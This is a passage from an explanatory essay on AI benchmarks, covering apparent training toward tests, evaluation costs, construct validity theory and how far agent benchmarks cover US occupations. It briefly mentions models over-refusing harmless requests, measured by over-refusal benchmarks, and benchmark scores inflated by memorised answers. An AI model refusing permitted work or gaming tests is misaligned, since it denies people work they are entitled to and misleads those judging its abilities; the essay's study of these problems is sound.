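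Mercor has extended other benchmarks too, and its new tasks differ in difficulty from the old ones. Opus 5 scores 52.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 61.0% on the extended version, perhaps because the original contributors kept only questions that models had failed. The extension of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked set of software faults, gives better evidence of training toward the test. Fable 5 falls from 95.9% on the original to 78.7% on the extension, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores almost the same on both, at 82.9% and 82.7%. If the new tasks were merely harder, both models' scores should have fallen. However, there are only 50 new tasks, so some of the difference could be chance.

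Grading is another possible cause. In the original design of *GDPval*, experts pick which of two outputs they prefer. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a different procedure for the public tasks, in which each model gets four runs and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the judge. Stricter criteria for the new tasks could lower every score even if the quality of the work stayed the same.

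Mercor's test of agents shows how much the scoring rule can matter. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which uses tasks created by bankers, consultants and lawyers, reported a top score of 24.0% in January. In Mercor's November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 84.2%. The January score is the share of tasks on which an agent met every criterion, but the November ranking uses the average share of criteria met, as Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains. Between January and November, Mercor (2026) also made tasks harder and changed the judge. Because of these changes, the two scores don't show how much the agents improved.

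Mercor also has a commercial interest in the gap. It offers more than 50,000 tasks that are "ready to train on today", and its growth relies on the biggest AI companies, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Low scores on new tasks help Mercor advertise the tasks it sells. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want the experiment repeated by someone with no commercial interest in the result. The same network of experts also writes both Mercor's test tasks and its training tasks, so a developer that buys the training tasks may gain an advantage on the private tests without seeing them.

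Training toward the test probably explains part of the fall in GDPval scores, since the models' scores fell by such different amounts. How much it explains is unknown. To measure that, someone would have to show that people find the old and new tasks equally hard, and then have the same graders mark both sets without knowing which was which.

### New uses and new questions

Developers' announcements give some idea of how tests follow uses. Tests of agents followed once agents had become products. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning were new that year, as were seven of the 13 that test whether an agent can coordinate several tools. The number of mathematics benchmarks fell from 14 published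 in 2024 to eight in 2025.

New uses require new tests only if success on the old ones does not carry over. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks researchers could test for carry-over directly, for example by having a system play a newly released video game. Adamczewski doubts that researchers would learn much from the result about how well the system would do as a temporary office worker. If he is right, systems have to be tested on each kind of work people use them for, but far fewer tests would be enough if general ability carries over well.

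The gap between scores and economic effects has pushed test-makers in the same direction. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a system that could answer questions like GPQA's to affect the economy far more than such systems did. One possible explanation is that the test was too unlike real work, which is a reason to build a more realistic one, as OpenAI did with GDPval. But slow adoption could also explain the gap, and a better test would not fix that.

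The scope of testing also grows as governments ask new questions, such as what systems could do with more resources than a standard test allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models with large computing budgets on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic and healthcare tasks. It found that tests with a fixed budget can understate agents' abilities.

Governments also have reason to find out early what AI can do. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. An ability that only a rich laboratory can afford to run today may soon be available to almost anyone, and a government that waits until it is common to test for it will have little time to prepare.

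Buyers mostly want to know whether a system can do a particular job. Mercor now runs benchmarks that it or its partners built with Harvey for law, with the finance-software company Ramp for accounting, and with Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, for banking support. These tests address buyers' questions, but Harvey, Ramp and Sierra also sell software in the same fields, so it is hard to separate what customers wanted to know from what suppliers wanted to demonstrate.

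### What tests cost to build

Tests that challenge current systems need expert writers, who are expensive. The crowdsourced benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample are older on average than the rest. Students collected the questions for MMLU in 2020, while people who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions for GPQA in 2023. Prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 per question in the final set, excluding other expenses. Mercor paid 76 professionals with an average of 7.25 years' experience to work on the first version of *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), a benchmark of work in banking, consulting, law and medicine.

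Heiner argues that useful tests increasingly require people who can do more than the systems they are testing. He says the cheaper methods have problems because public material brings contamination, AI assistance makes the test circular, small samples are noisy, and cheap labour lacks expertise. This conclusion is convenient for Surge, which supplies expensive labour, but it does fit the history of the benchmarks.

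Test-makers rarely publish their total spending. Adamczewski guesses that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GDPval. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, can be a large expense by itself. If two lawyers each complete 100 tasks that take 20 hours apiece, they work 4,000 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that costs $400,000, excluding the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

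High prices lead to small tests, which can fail to separate the best models even when none of them has mastered the work. MMLU has 15,908 questions, whereas Mercor's list includes 100 accounting tasks, 85 engineering tasks and 97 banking-support tasks. The top five models in banking support score between 55.7% and 59.8%, with margins of error of eight or nine points either way, so the published scores give little basis for ranking them. All five are still far from 100%. The test already looks stagnated, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms, though Sierra released it only in March 2026.

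### What tests cost to run

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for running existing benchmarks. Agents cost more to test than chatbots because each task can take many steps, and every step uses computing time.

| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2022 | One commercial model on the full suite of 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | Up to $2,829 |
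| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 machine-learning papers, with grading | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 |
| The same, with eight runs each | As above, to measure consistency | About $320,000 |

Older tests can be made much cheaper to run. Researchers cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of around 2%, because a few well-chosen questions are enough to show most of the difference between models. For agent tests, the best comparable method cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The choice of harness also affects the cost. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%.

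Time may come to limit testing as much as money does. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told a conference panel in July 2026 that models would soon be able to work on a task for weeks or indefinitely. Testing a model could then take longer than training it, The Information reported.

These costs limit who can check a developer's claims. Cottier estimates that thorough, timely testing may cost millions of dollars a year. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford that, but most university groups can't. If the trend continues, the broadest tests will increasingly be limited to developers and well-funded institutes.

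### Whether saturation is a problem

Burnham thinks pessimism about benchmarks is overdone. He calls the present almost "a golden age of benchmarking", because benchmarks can reveal much more about capable models. He thinks the share of interesting questions that researchers can answer with benchmarks may be shrinking, while the total amount they learn from them grows. He considers even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release useful, since it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. He also points out that good tests can outlast a change in technology. GPQA dates from late 2023, before the current kind of reasoning model, and by his account models did not saturate it until about two years later.

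Burnham suggests comparing the money spent on benchmarks with AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski similarly argues that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so the benefits of testing may keep pace with its cost. AI also helps to build the tests. Adamczewski guesses that it doubles his own speed, though he warns that people are bad at estimating this.

Akhtar and colleagues partly agree. They regard saturation as neutral, and as good news when a valid test shows that models have mastered a task. But their index cannot identify those cases, and the ERNIE results show that a high score may come from memorised answers. Burnham sets aside outright cheating of that kind. His argument is strongest for someone who wants to know what AI can do in general. Buyers usually have to choose between models, and his argument helps them less when two models both score 95%.

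### What is easy to grade and what sells

A more sceptical explanation is that convenience and profit determine what gets tested. Convenience clearly mattered for a long time. Mathematics and programming have answers that a machine can check, and ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data include mathematics. Even in the five most popular tests of general knowledge, 30.4% of the questions are about science, compared with 7.3% about law and 3.1% about art and design.

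Convenience explains the recent growth less well, because legal memos and business plans are hard to grade. But model judges have made grading them cheaper, and test-makers moved into professional work in large numbers once such judges were available. Cheaper grading may have widened the scope of testing as much as any new question from users.

The evidence on profit is mostly about who makes the tests. In Baack and colleagues' data, 43.9% of benchmark authors work in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures are 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and more than half of these dated from 2025. Comparing models is also difficult because 63.2% of the 231 benchmarks chosen appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers also disagreed about what a test measures.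 They presented LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as a test of programming in only 53.7% of cases, and at other times as a test of reasoning or of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements mainly to position their products in the market. Their data support this, though announcements are a form of advertising. The study excludes the technical documents in which developers report many other results, so it cannot show that profit decides what developers test in private.

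Demand from users and the hope of profit would both lead to more tests in law, banking and software, where there are many users and large budgets. Only demand from users would also lead to tests of things that matter to users but do not help to sell a model. None of the 231 benchmarks tested how a model portrays race and gender, or whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

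## Whether a test measures the ability it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability, or construct, that its label names. Whoever reports a benchmark score chooses the label, and the choice may be wrong. For example, developers can present the same LiveCodeBench items as a test of programming in one announcement and of reasoning in the next.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of personality and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and show in their test performance. Testers have to investigate construct validity when no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines that attribute. An employer who only wants to know how fast someone types can use a typing test without worrying about constructs, but there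 is no such direct measure of reasoning.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, the correlation is enough. The claim that the questionnaire measures anxiety needs more support, because academic ambition could produce the same correlation. In the example, the scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Anxiety gets its meaning from this web of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network.

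Validity can be treated as a matter of degree. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation, and further studies could narrow the range.

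### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the items represent the whole range of tasks in question. Some AI benchmarks reuse problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bars calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on these problems would not predict how a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

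Criterion evidence compares scores with an outcome that matters in its own right. A block-arranging test may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer has no interest in arranging blocks. Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own staff's work could supply this kind of evidence for its index of AI capabilities if models with higher index scores also did the work better, though six models are too few for the result to be conclusive.

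Convergent evidence comes from agreement between different tests of the same construct. If two benchmarks measure social bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order, even if one is multiple-choice and the other requires free text.

Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other things. If a reasoning benchmark ranks models exactly as a trivia quiz does, its rankings give no evidence that it measures anything the quiz doesn't. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite a classic failure, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the matching part of a test of general mental alertness, so the scores gave no evidence of a separate social intelligence.

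### Reliable but invalid

A test is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when repeated. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods as different as possible. Running a benchmark twice therefore tests only its reliability.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 items from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, and told them to reply in a single word. But 52 of the items asked for a two-step route. The correct route from the office to the garden, for example, was "west north", so a model that obeyed the instruction and answered "west" got no credit. On these 52 items, 47 models scored zero. Repeating the test would give much the same result, and adding more items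 of this kind would only narrow the error bars. Readers still could not tell from the zeros whether a model can work out a route. The test lacks what *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) calls internal validity, which is assurance that the result comes from the factor under study and not from something else.

Faults like this are easy to fix once somebody reads the items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a problem that is harder to notice, in which a benchmark gives consistent scores while leaving out much of the ability it is meant to measure. Making a test more consistent can make this worse. A test with questions only on contract law would probably give more consistent results than one covering several areas of law, but it would be a poorer test of law.

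### The argument against general benchmarks

Better items can repair a test of contract law. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that nothing can repair a benchmark of general ability. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. One room is for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper's main targets are ImageNet and GLUE, and its argument has five steps:

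1. Every benchmark is specific, because it consists of particular tasks that somebody picked.
2. Every benchmark is finite, because it has a closed set of items.
3. Every benchmark is contextual, because it reflects the language, place and outlook of its makers.
4. General ability, such as understanding language or recognising objects, has none of these limits.
5. Therefore no benchmark can stand for general ability.

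The evidence for the first premise comes from how test-makers chose their tasks. According to Raji et al., GLUE's designers collected tasks that their colleagues found interesting and filtered them partly by licence and file format. No theory of language guided the selection, and it left out pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean.

The second premise matters most for abilities that depend on knowledge of the world. GLUE combines linguistic knowledge, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the endless facts a reader might need. An analysis cited for the third premise found that 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China. Searching for wedding pictures in Hindi would have produced very different results.

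A larger benchmark would not escape the argument, just as more rooms would not complete Grover's museum.

### How much the argument rules out

The conclusion follows from these premises only if we also assume that something specific, finite and contextual cannot be good evidence about something without those limits. Ordinary measurement shows that this assumption is false. A finite poll of 1,000 voters can be good evidence about a whole electorate, and the height of a specific column of mercury can be good evidence about temperature. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first accepted the thermometer because its readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They came to trust it more than that sense because it gave more regular results, for instance when they measured melting points, and because physicists could eventually explain why it worked.

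Raji and colleagues could reply that pollsters know which population they are sampling, while nobody has a list of everything that language understanding involves. This is a serious problem for GLUE, but less so for a test whose makers can specify the population, such as all the tasks in a given set of occupations, and draw items from it by a known method.

Another reply is that people who use tests need general constructs. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor must often predict behaviour in situations that no study has covered, and can do so only through a concept like anxiety. A company considering a new use for an AI system is in the same position. The full argument would also count against the alternatives that Raji and colleagues recommend for studying broad abilities, including audits and systematic test suites, because these are finite too.

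To make general constructs testable, Freiesleben (2026) proposes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers specify the nomological network before they write any items. For reasoning, he would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory that arranges human abilities in three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A reasoning test would then have to include several kinds of task, such as number sequences, logical syllogisms and multistep planning, and its scores would have to relate to those for memory and other capabilities as the theory predicts. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, but a language model can take any number of tests.

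The approach's weak point is its reliance on a theory of human abilities, since abilities that occur together in people may not do so in a machine. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one. He still prefers his approach to the causal account of validity, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which requires that the construct exist and cause the scores. Research into the inner workings of language models has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and he thinks this is too little to show that a model contains something like reasoning.

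A more cautious approach begins with the claim the score is supposed to support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out four steps: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference accordingly. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) is more pessimistic. It accepts that a benchmark score often predicts results on similar test sets, but argues that benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities, even in combination.

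The argument is therefore a sound objection to overclaiming, and to benchmarks whose makers picked convenient tasks and called the average "language understanding". It does not rule out a broad test whose makers state the population of tasks it covers, sample that population defensibly and limit their claims to it. Raji and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they agree that GLUE can show how well a system generalises across its tasks, and they want test-makers to keep building benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks.

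They also object to averaging results across tasks that need different levels of accuracy, even when the test is well sampled. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Neither the botanist nor the mushroom picker could tell from an average of the two results whether the system was accurate enough for their purpose.

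### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often test-makers deal with these problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM", which left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read them and kept 445. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, on how it defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored the responses and justified its claims. Two experts independently coded 46 papers. Their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few points in the results mean little.

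Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. This means that about 37% of all the papers had a contested definition, 22% had none, and 41% had one that experts widely accept. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can at least see what the test-maker meant.

Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers. The standard was low, since an author's argument that a design better captured users' intentions could count. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind, which is the first step towards convergent evidence. Content evidence was often weak too, as 39.3% of the papers relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of whatever data was at hand. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare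 results.

Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from this lack of evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading, because a paper can fail to defend a valid test. Bean and colleagues apply their own checklist to GSM8K and find several gaps, including no analysis of models' errors, but still judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are concerned about readers who take the score as a measure of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

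The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages are weak evidence about many of the newest tests of professional work, including Harvey's.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks with the same label agree, using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Psychologists usually check a new test against one that has already been validated, but AI has few if any validated benchmarks. The researchers therefore grouped the benchmarks by what each claimed to measure, using four capability labels, such as reasoning, and seven safety labels, such as bias. They then compared how every pair of benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are right, benchmarks that share a label should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

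They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four others, including bAbI, whose required answer format distorted the ranking. Among the remaining 48, safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. Correlations between two refusal benchmarks, two bias benchmarks or two benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative. On average, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities.

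Low agreement between bias tests does not show which test is invalid, or whether any is. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. If so, valid tests of each would disagree, and a developer who reports a single bias score leaves out most of those tendencies.

The capability benchmarks, by contrast, did not clearly separate reasoning from knowledge. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks, which included GSM8K and questions from the US law school admission test, matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU about as closely as they matched one another. Only the summarisation rankings differed from the rest.

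The researchers checked this with individual answers, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. They fitted the formula to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with one ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict held-back answers better. The table gives the average improvement in AUC, the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

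| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating abilities as separate helped no more for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. It helped most for refusal paired with over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Test-makers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks miss. The labels do mark a real difference here, since models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other (average correlation −0.42).

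Some benchmarks appear to measure a different ability from the one they name. One item in BBQ, a bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, with a difference of 0.15 in average correlation. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

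The format of a test also affected the rankings. Campbell and Fiske warned that every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In Desai and colleagues' data, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is the least secure of these findings. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat tiny ones at almost everything. Any two capability tests would therefore rank them similarly, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children of different ages. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate out this general capability, which a factor analysis could do. The models' age is less of a concern, since eight of the nine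 main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

### What a social scientist would do differently

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced. The concepts being measured, like democracy and ideology, are abstract, and people disagree about what they mean. Social scientists separate four things that AI researchers often conflate: the broad concept, an explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements.

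Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A designer following their advice would first decide which groups to include, then define "demeaning" by observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Members of those groups could challenge the definition before anyone wrote test items or trained annotators. In one of the researchers' own projects, the list of patterns had left out calling disabled people "inspirational". Most people can argue about a definition like this, but few outside the field can find the same omission in a scoring program.

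The designer would wait until then to build the instrument, choose the population of AI responses to sample, and collect several kinds of evidence about validity, including the consequences of using the scores. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, went almost directly from a loose definition to crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

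This takes time, and a team that only wants to compare two versions of its own model may not need it. Wallach and colleagues recommend higher standards of evidence where more depends on the result. They argue from the experience of other fields and do not compare benchmarks built both ways, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They warn AI researchers against simply borrowing competency tests designed for people.

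### What a bar exam score shows about legal practice

When GPT-4 took the bar exam in 2023, Forbes reported that the model had beaten 90% of the people trying to pass. Readers might draw at least three conclusions from this result: that GPT-4 can answer bar exam questions, that it knows a lot of law, and that it can do a lawyer's work.

The score directly supports the first claim and is reasonable evidence for the second, as long as the questions were new to the model. Lawyers designed the exam to sample the law that a beginner should know, which gives it some content validity as a test of legal knowledge but much less as a test of practice. An exam question includes the relevant facts, whereas the Crestview memo required the system to find them among deal papers that might not matter. Neither test involves calming a client, negotiating with the other side or noticing that the client has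 asked the wrong question.

A human candidate's bar exam score supports broader conclusions than an AI system's because examiners already know other things about human candidates. Most have spent years at law school, and nearly all can talk to a client and remember the conversation the next day, so the exam can leave these abilities out. An AI system may lack them, so evaluators have to test for them.

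GPT-4's results also depended on format. In Martinez's re-analysis, it ranked much lower among qualified attorneys on the written parts than on the whole exam, so the multiple-choice questions must have raised its total. The written result is more relevant because lawyers do much of their work in writing. GPT-4 also did far better on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination than on the writing section. With two subjects and two formats, this is a rough version of the comparison that Campbell and Fiske recommend, though it covers only one model.

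Discriminant evidence would require many models' scores on both the bar exam and a medical exam. If both exams ranked the models the same way, the bar scores would mostly reflect general knowledge rather than legal ability in particular. Criterion evidence would require lawyers to grade the same models' work on real matters without knowing which model produced it. Researchers would then compare those grades with the bar scores.

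Developers can also train a model on practice questions, which makes its score harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to check the effect of coaching that would work here. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning in school, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. A developer could have lawyers grade a model's memos before and after training it on bar questions. If the bar score rose but the memos did not improve, the higher score would be no reason to give the model more legal work.

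## How much of human work the tests cover

The bar exam can sample the law because lawyers broadly agree on what a beginner should know. A test of work in general would need a similar outline of everything people do at work. Most researchers use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides about 1,000 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. It relies heavily on surveys of people who do the jobs. Its 22 tasks for lawyers include drafting legal documents, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants.

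With such a list, coverage can be written as a fraction:

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here i is an entry on the list, cᵢ is 1 if the tests cover that entry and 0 if they do not, and wᵢ is the entry's weight. If all the weights are equal, coverage is the fraction of entries the tests cover.

The measured share of human work that the tests cover depends on three choices. The unit counted can be a task, an occupation or a family of jobs. A unit can count as covered if it has one test item, or only if it has 50. Units can be weighted equally or by number of workers, wages or hours. Suppose a job has ten tasks and the tests cover only one, which takes up half the working week. Coverage of that job is 10% if its tasks are weighted equally and 50% if they are weighted by hours. If the unit is the job itself and one covered task is enough, coverage is 100%.

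### Forty-three agent benchmarks

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. It included only tests of agents, which excludes exams like MMLU. The researchers used GPT-5 to match the test tasks to entries on two lists drawn from O\*NET. One list arranges work by domain, from 23 job families down to occupations and their tasks. The other has 41 "skills", the researchers' term for activities that many jobs share, such as getting information or working with computers.

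To save computing power, the researchers had the model read only 10,288 of the tasks. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. Reshuffling the sampled tasks 500 times gave stable results, but this cannot show what the other 62,000 would have added. Those tasks would probably have added little, because the largest benchmarks are repetitive. WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks cover two job families, while the 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval cover 11.

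Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of domains (13 of 23) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41). Every domain figure in the paper's table of benchmarks is a multiple of 1/23, so the count seems to be of job families, although the paper's formula refers to complete paths down the list. If so, one test task about one kind of manager counts as covering all of management. GDPval scores 47.8% because it reaches 11 families, but its 44 occupations are only 4.3% of the 1,016 in O\*NET. Three of the skill figures are multiples of one ninth, which suggests the researchers calculated them from a coarser list of nine activities.

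The paper gives two different accounts of how people checked the model's matching. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Some disputed cases have no clear answer, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. An error rate of around one in ten would not change the general picture of where tests concentrate, but it matters more for coverage, because a single wrong match can make a whole job family count as covered.

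The concentration is therefore the study's most secure finding. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the same data as showing that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects like mathematics and coding. Management accounts for 1.4% of the matched examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, so a lack of computer work does not explain these low shares. They think test-makers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. They also acknowledge that software can do work in many other fields, so a programming test may be relevant to people who aren't programmers.

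*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* appears to overstate the size of the computing workforce. It says that computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share at 3.4% for May 2024, the year of the paper's data. The paper's own wage totals fit the official figure. Employers pay $563.6 billion a year to computer and mathematical workers and $869.8 billion to office and administrative staff, who hold 11.8% of jobs. If computing had 7.6% of jobs, its workers would earn about the same on average as office staff. At 3.4%, they earn a little more than twice as much, which is far more plausible. The higher figure may be a share of digital work only, because the researchers also calculated employment weighted by each occupation's share of digital tasks.

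The correction strengthens their argument because it means an even smaller part of the workforce gets most of the attention. Managers hold 7.1% of jobs and earn a total of $1,326.3 billion, more than twice what computing workers earn in total.

### Mercor's map of occupations

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, uses a finer list and a stricter rule to count coverage. A language model tagged each prompt in 29 benchmarks with all the O\*NET tasks it seemed to match. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts if at least one of its tasks is covered. The tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9%) and 208 of 923 occupations (22.5%).

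Even in the covered occupations, most tasks are untested. The tests cover an average of 4.4 tasks in each of these occupations, while a typical occupation on the list has about 20.

Coverage also varies greatly between job families. The tests reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 9 of 62 in education and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The ten least covered families are mostly manual and service work, such as construction, transport and food preparation. The tests reach 15 of the 382 occupations in these families, and none in six of the ten. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*, the ten families account for about 44% of US employment.

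There are gaps in office work too. The benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI could help with, but very few of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task AI could help with if employers spend more on total wages for that occupation, so test-makers seem to have started with the largest markets.

Mercor's best-known figure is that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. It takes its weights from Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. O\*NET records how often workers do each task, but not how long it takes. The researchers therefore asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer each time someone does it. They then calculated durations that fit these rankings and add up to a normal working day:

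Σ fₜdₜ = length of the working day.

Here fₜ is the average number of times a day workers do task t, and dₜ is how long the task takes each time. The task's share of working time is fₜdₜ divided by the length of the working day.

This kind of weighting can change a result considerably. AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks under a common method that gives an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. Those tasks, which include keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists, take up only 16% of the therapist's time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their estimates with data from workers in several occupations, but most of the durations are still based on a language model's rankings. Mercor's 90% depends on those rankings and on a model's tagging of the prompts, which human experts checked only for Mercor's own APEX benchmarks.

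The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Mercor warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, that the size of this error is hard to bound, and that its results are provisional. It limited the number of benchmarks in each job family, which lowers the figures for heavily tested fields like software. It also left out saturated benchmarks, so some tasks that AI systems already do well may appear untested. It excluded tests in which a model answers questions or gives advice, such as medical exams. The 90% is therefore the share of working hours that these 29 tests of agents largely miss, and other tests may cover some of that work.

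Mercor has a commercial interest in this gap, as it does in the low scores on its new tasks. But it included its own APEX tests even though some of their prompts are private, which can only have raised the coverage figures and so narrowed the gap.

### Several answers to one question

The table lists these figures with two more from Wan and colleagues, who wanted to test language models on every kind of work in the US economy.

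| Source | Entries on the list | Rule for counting an entry | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
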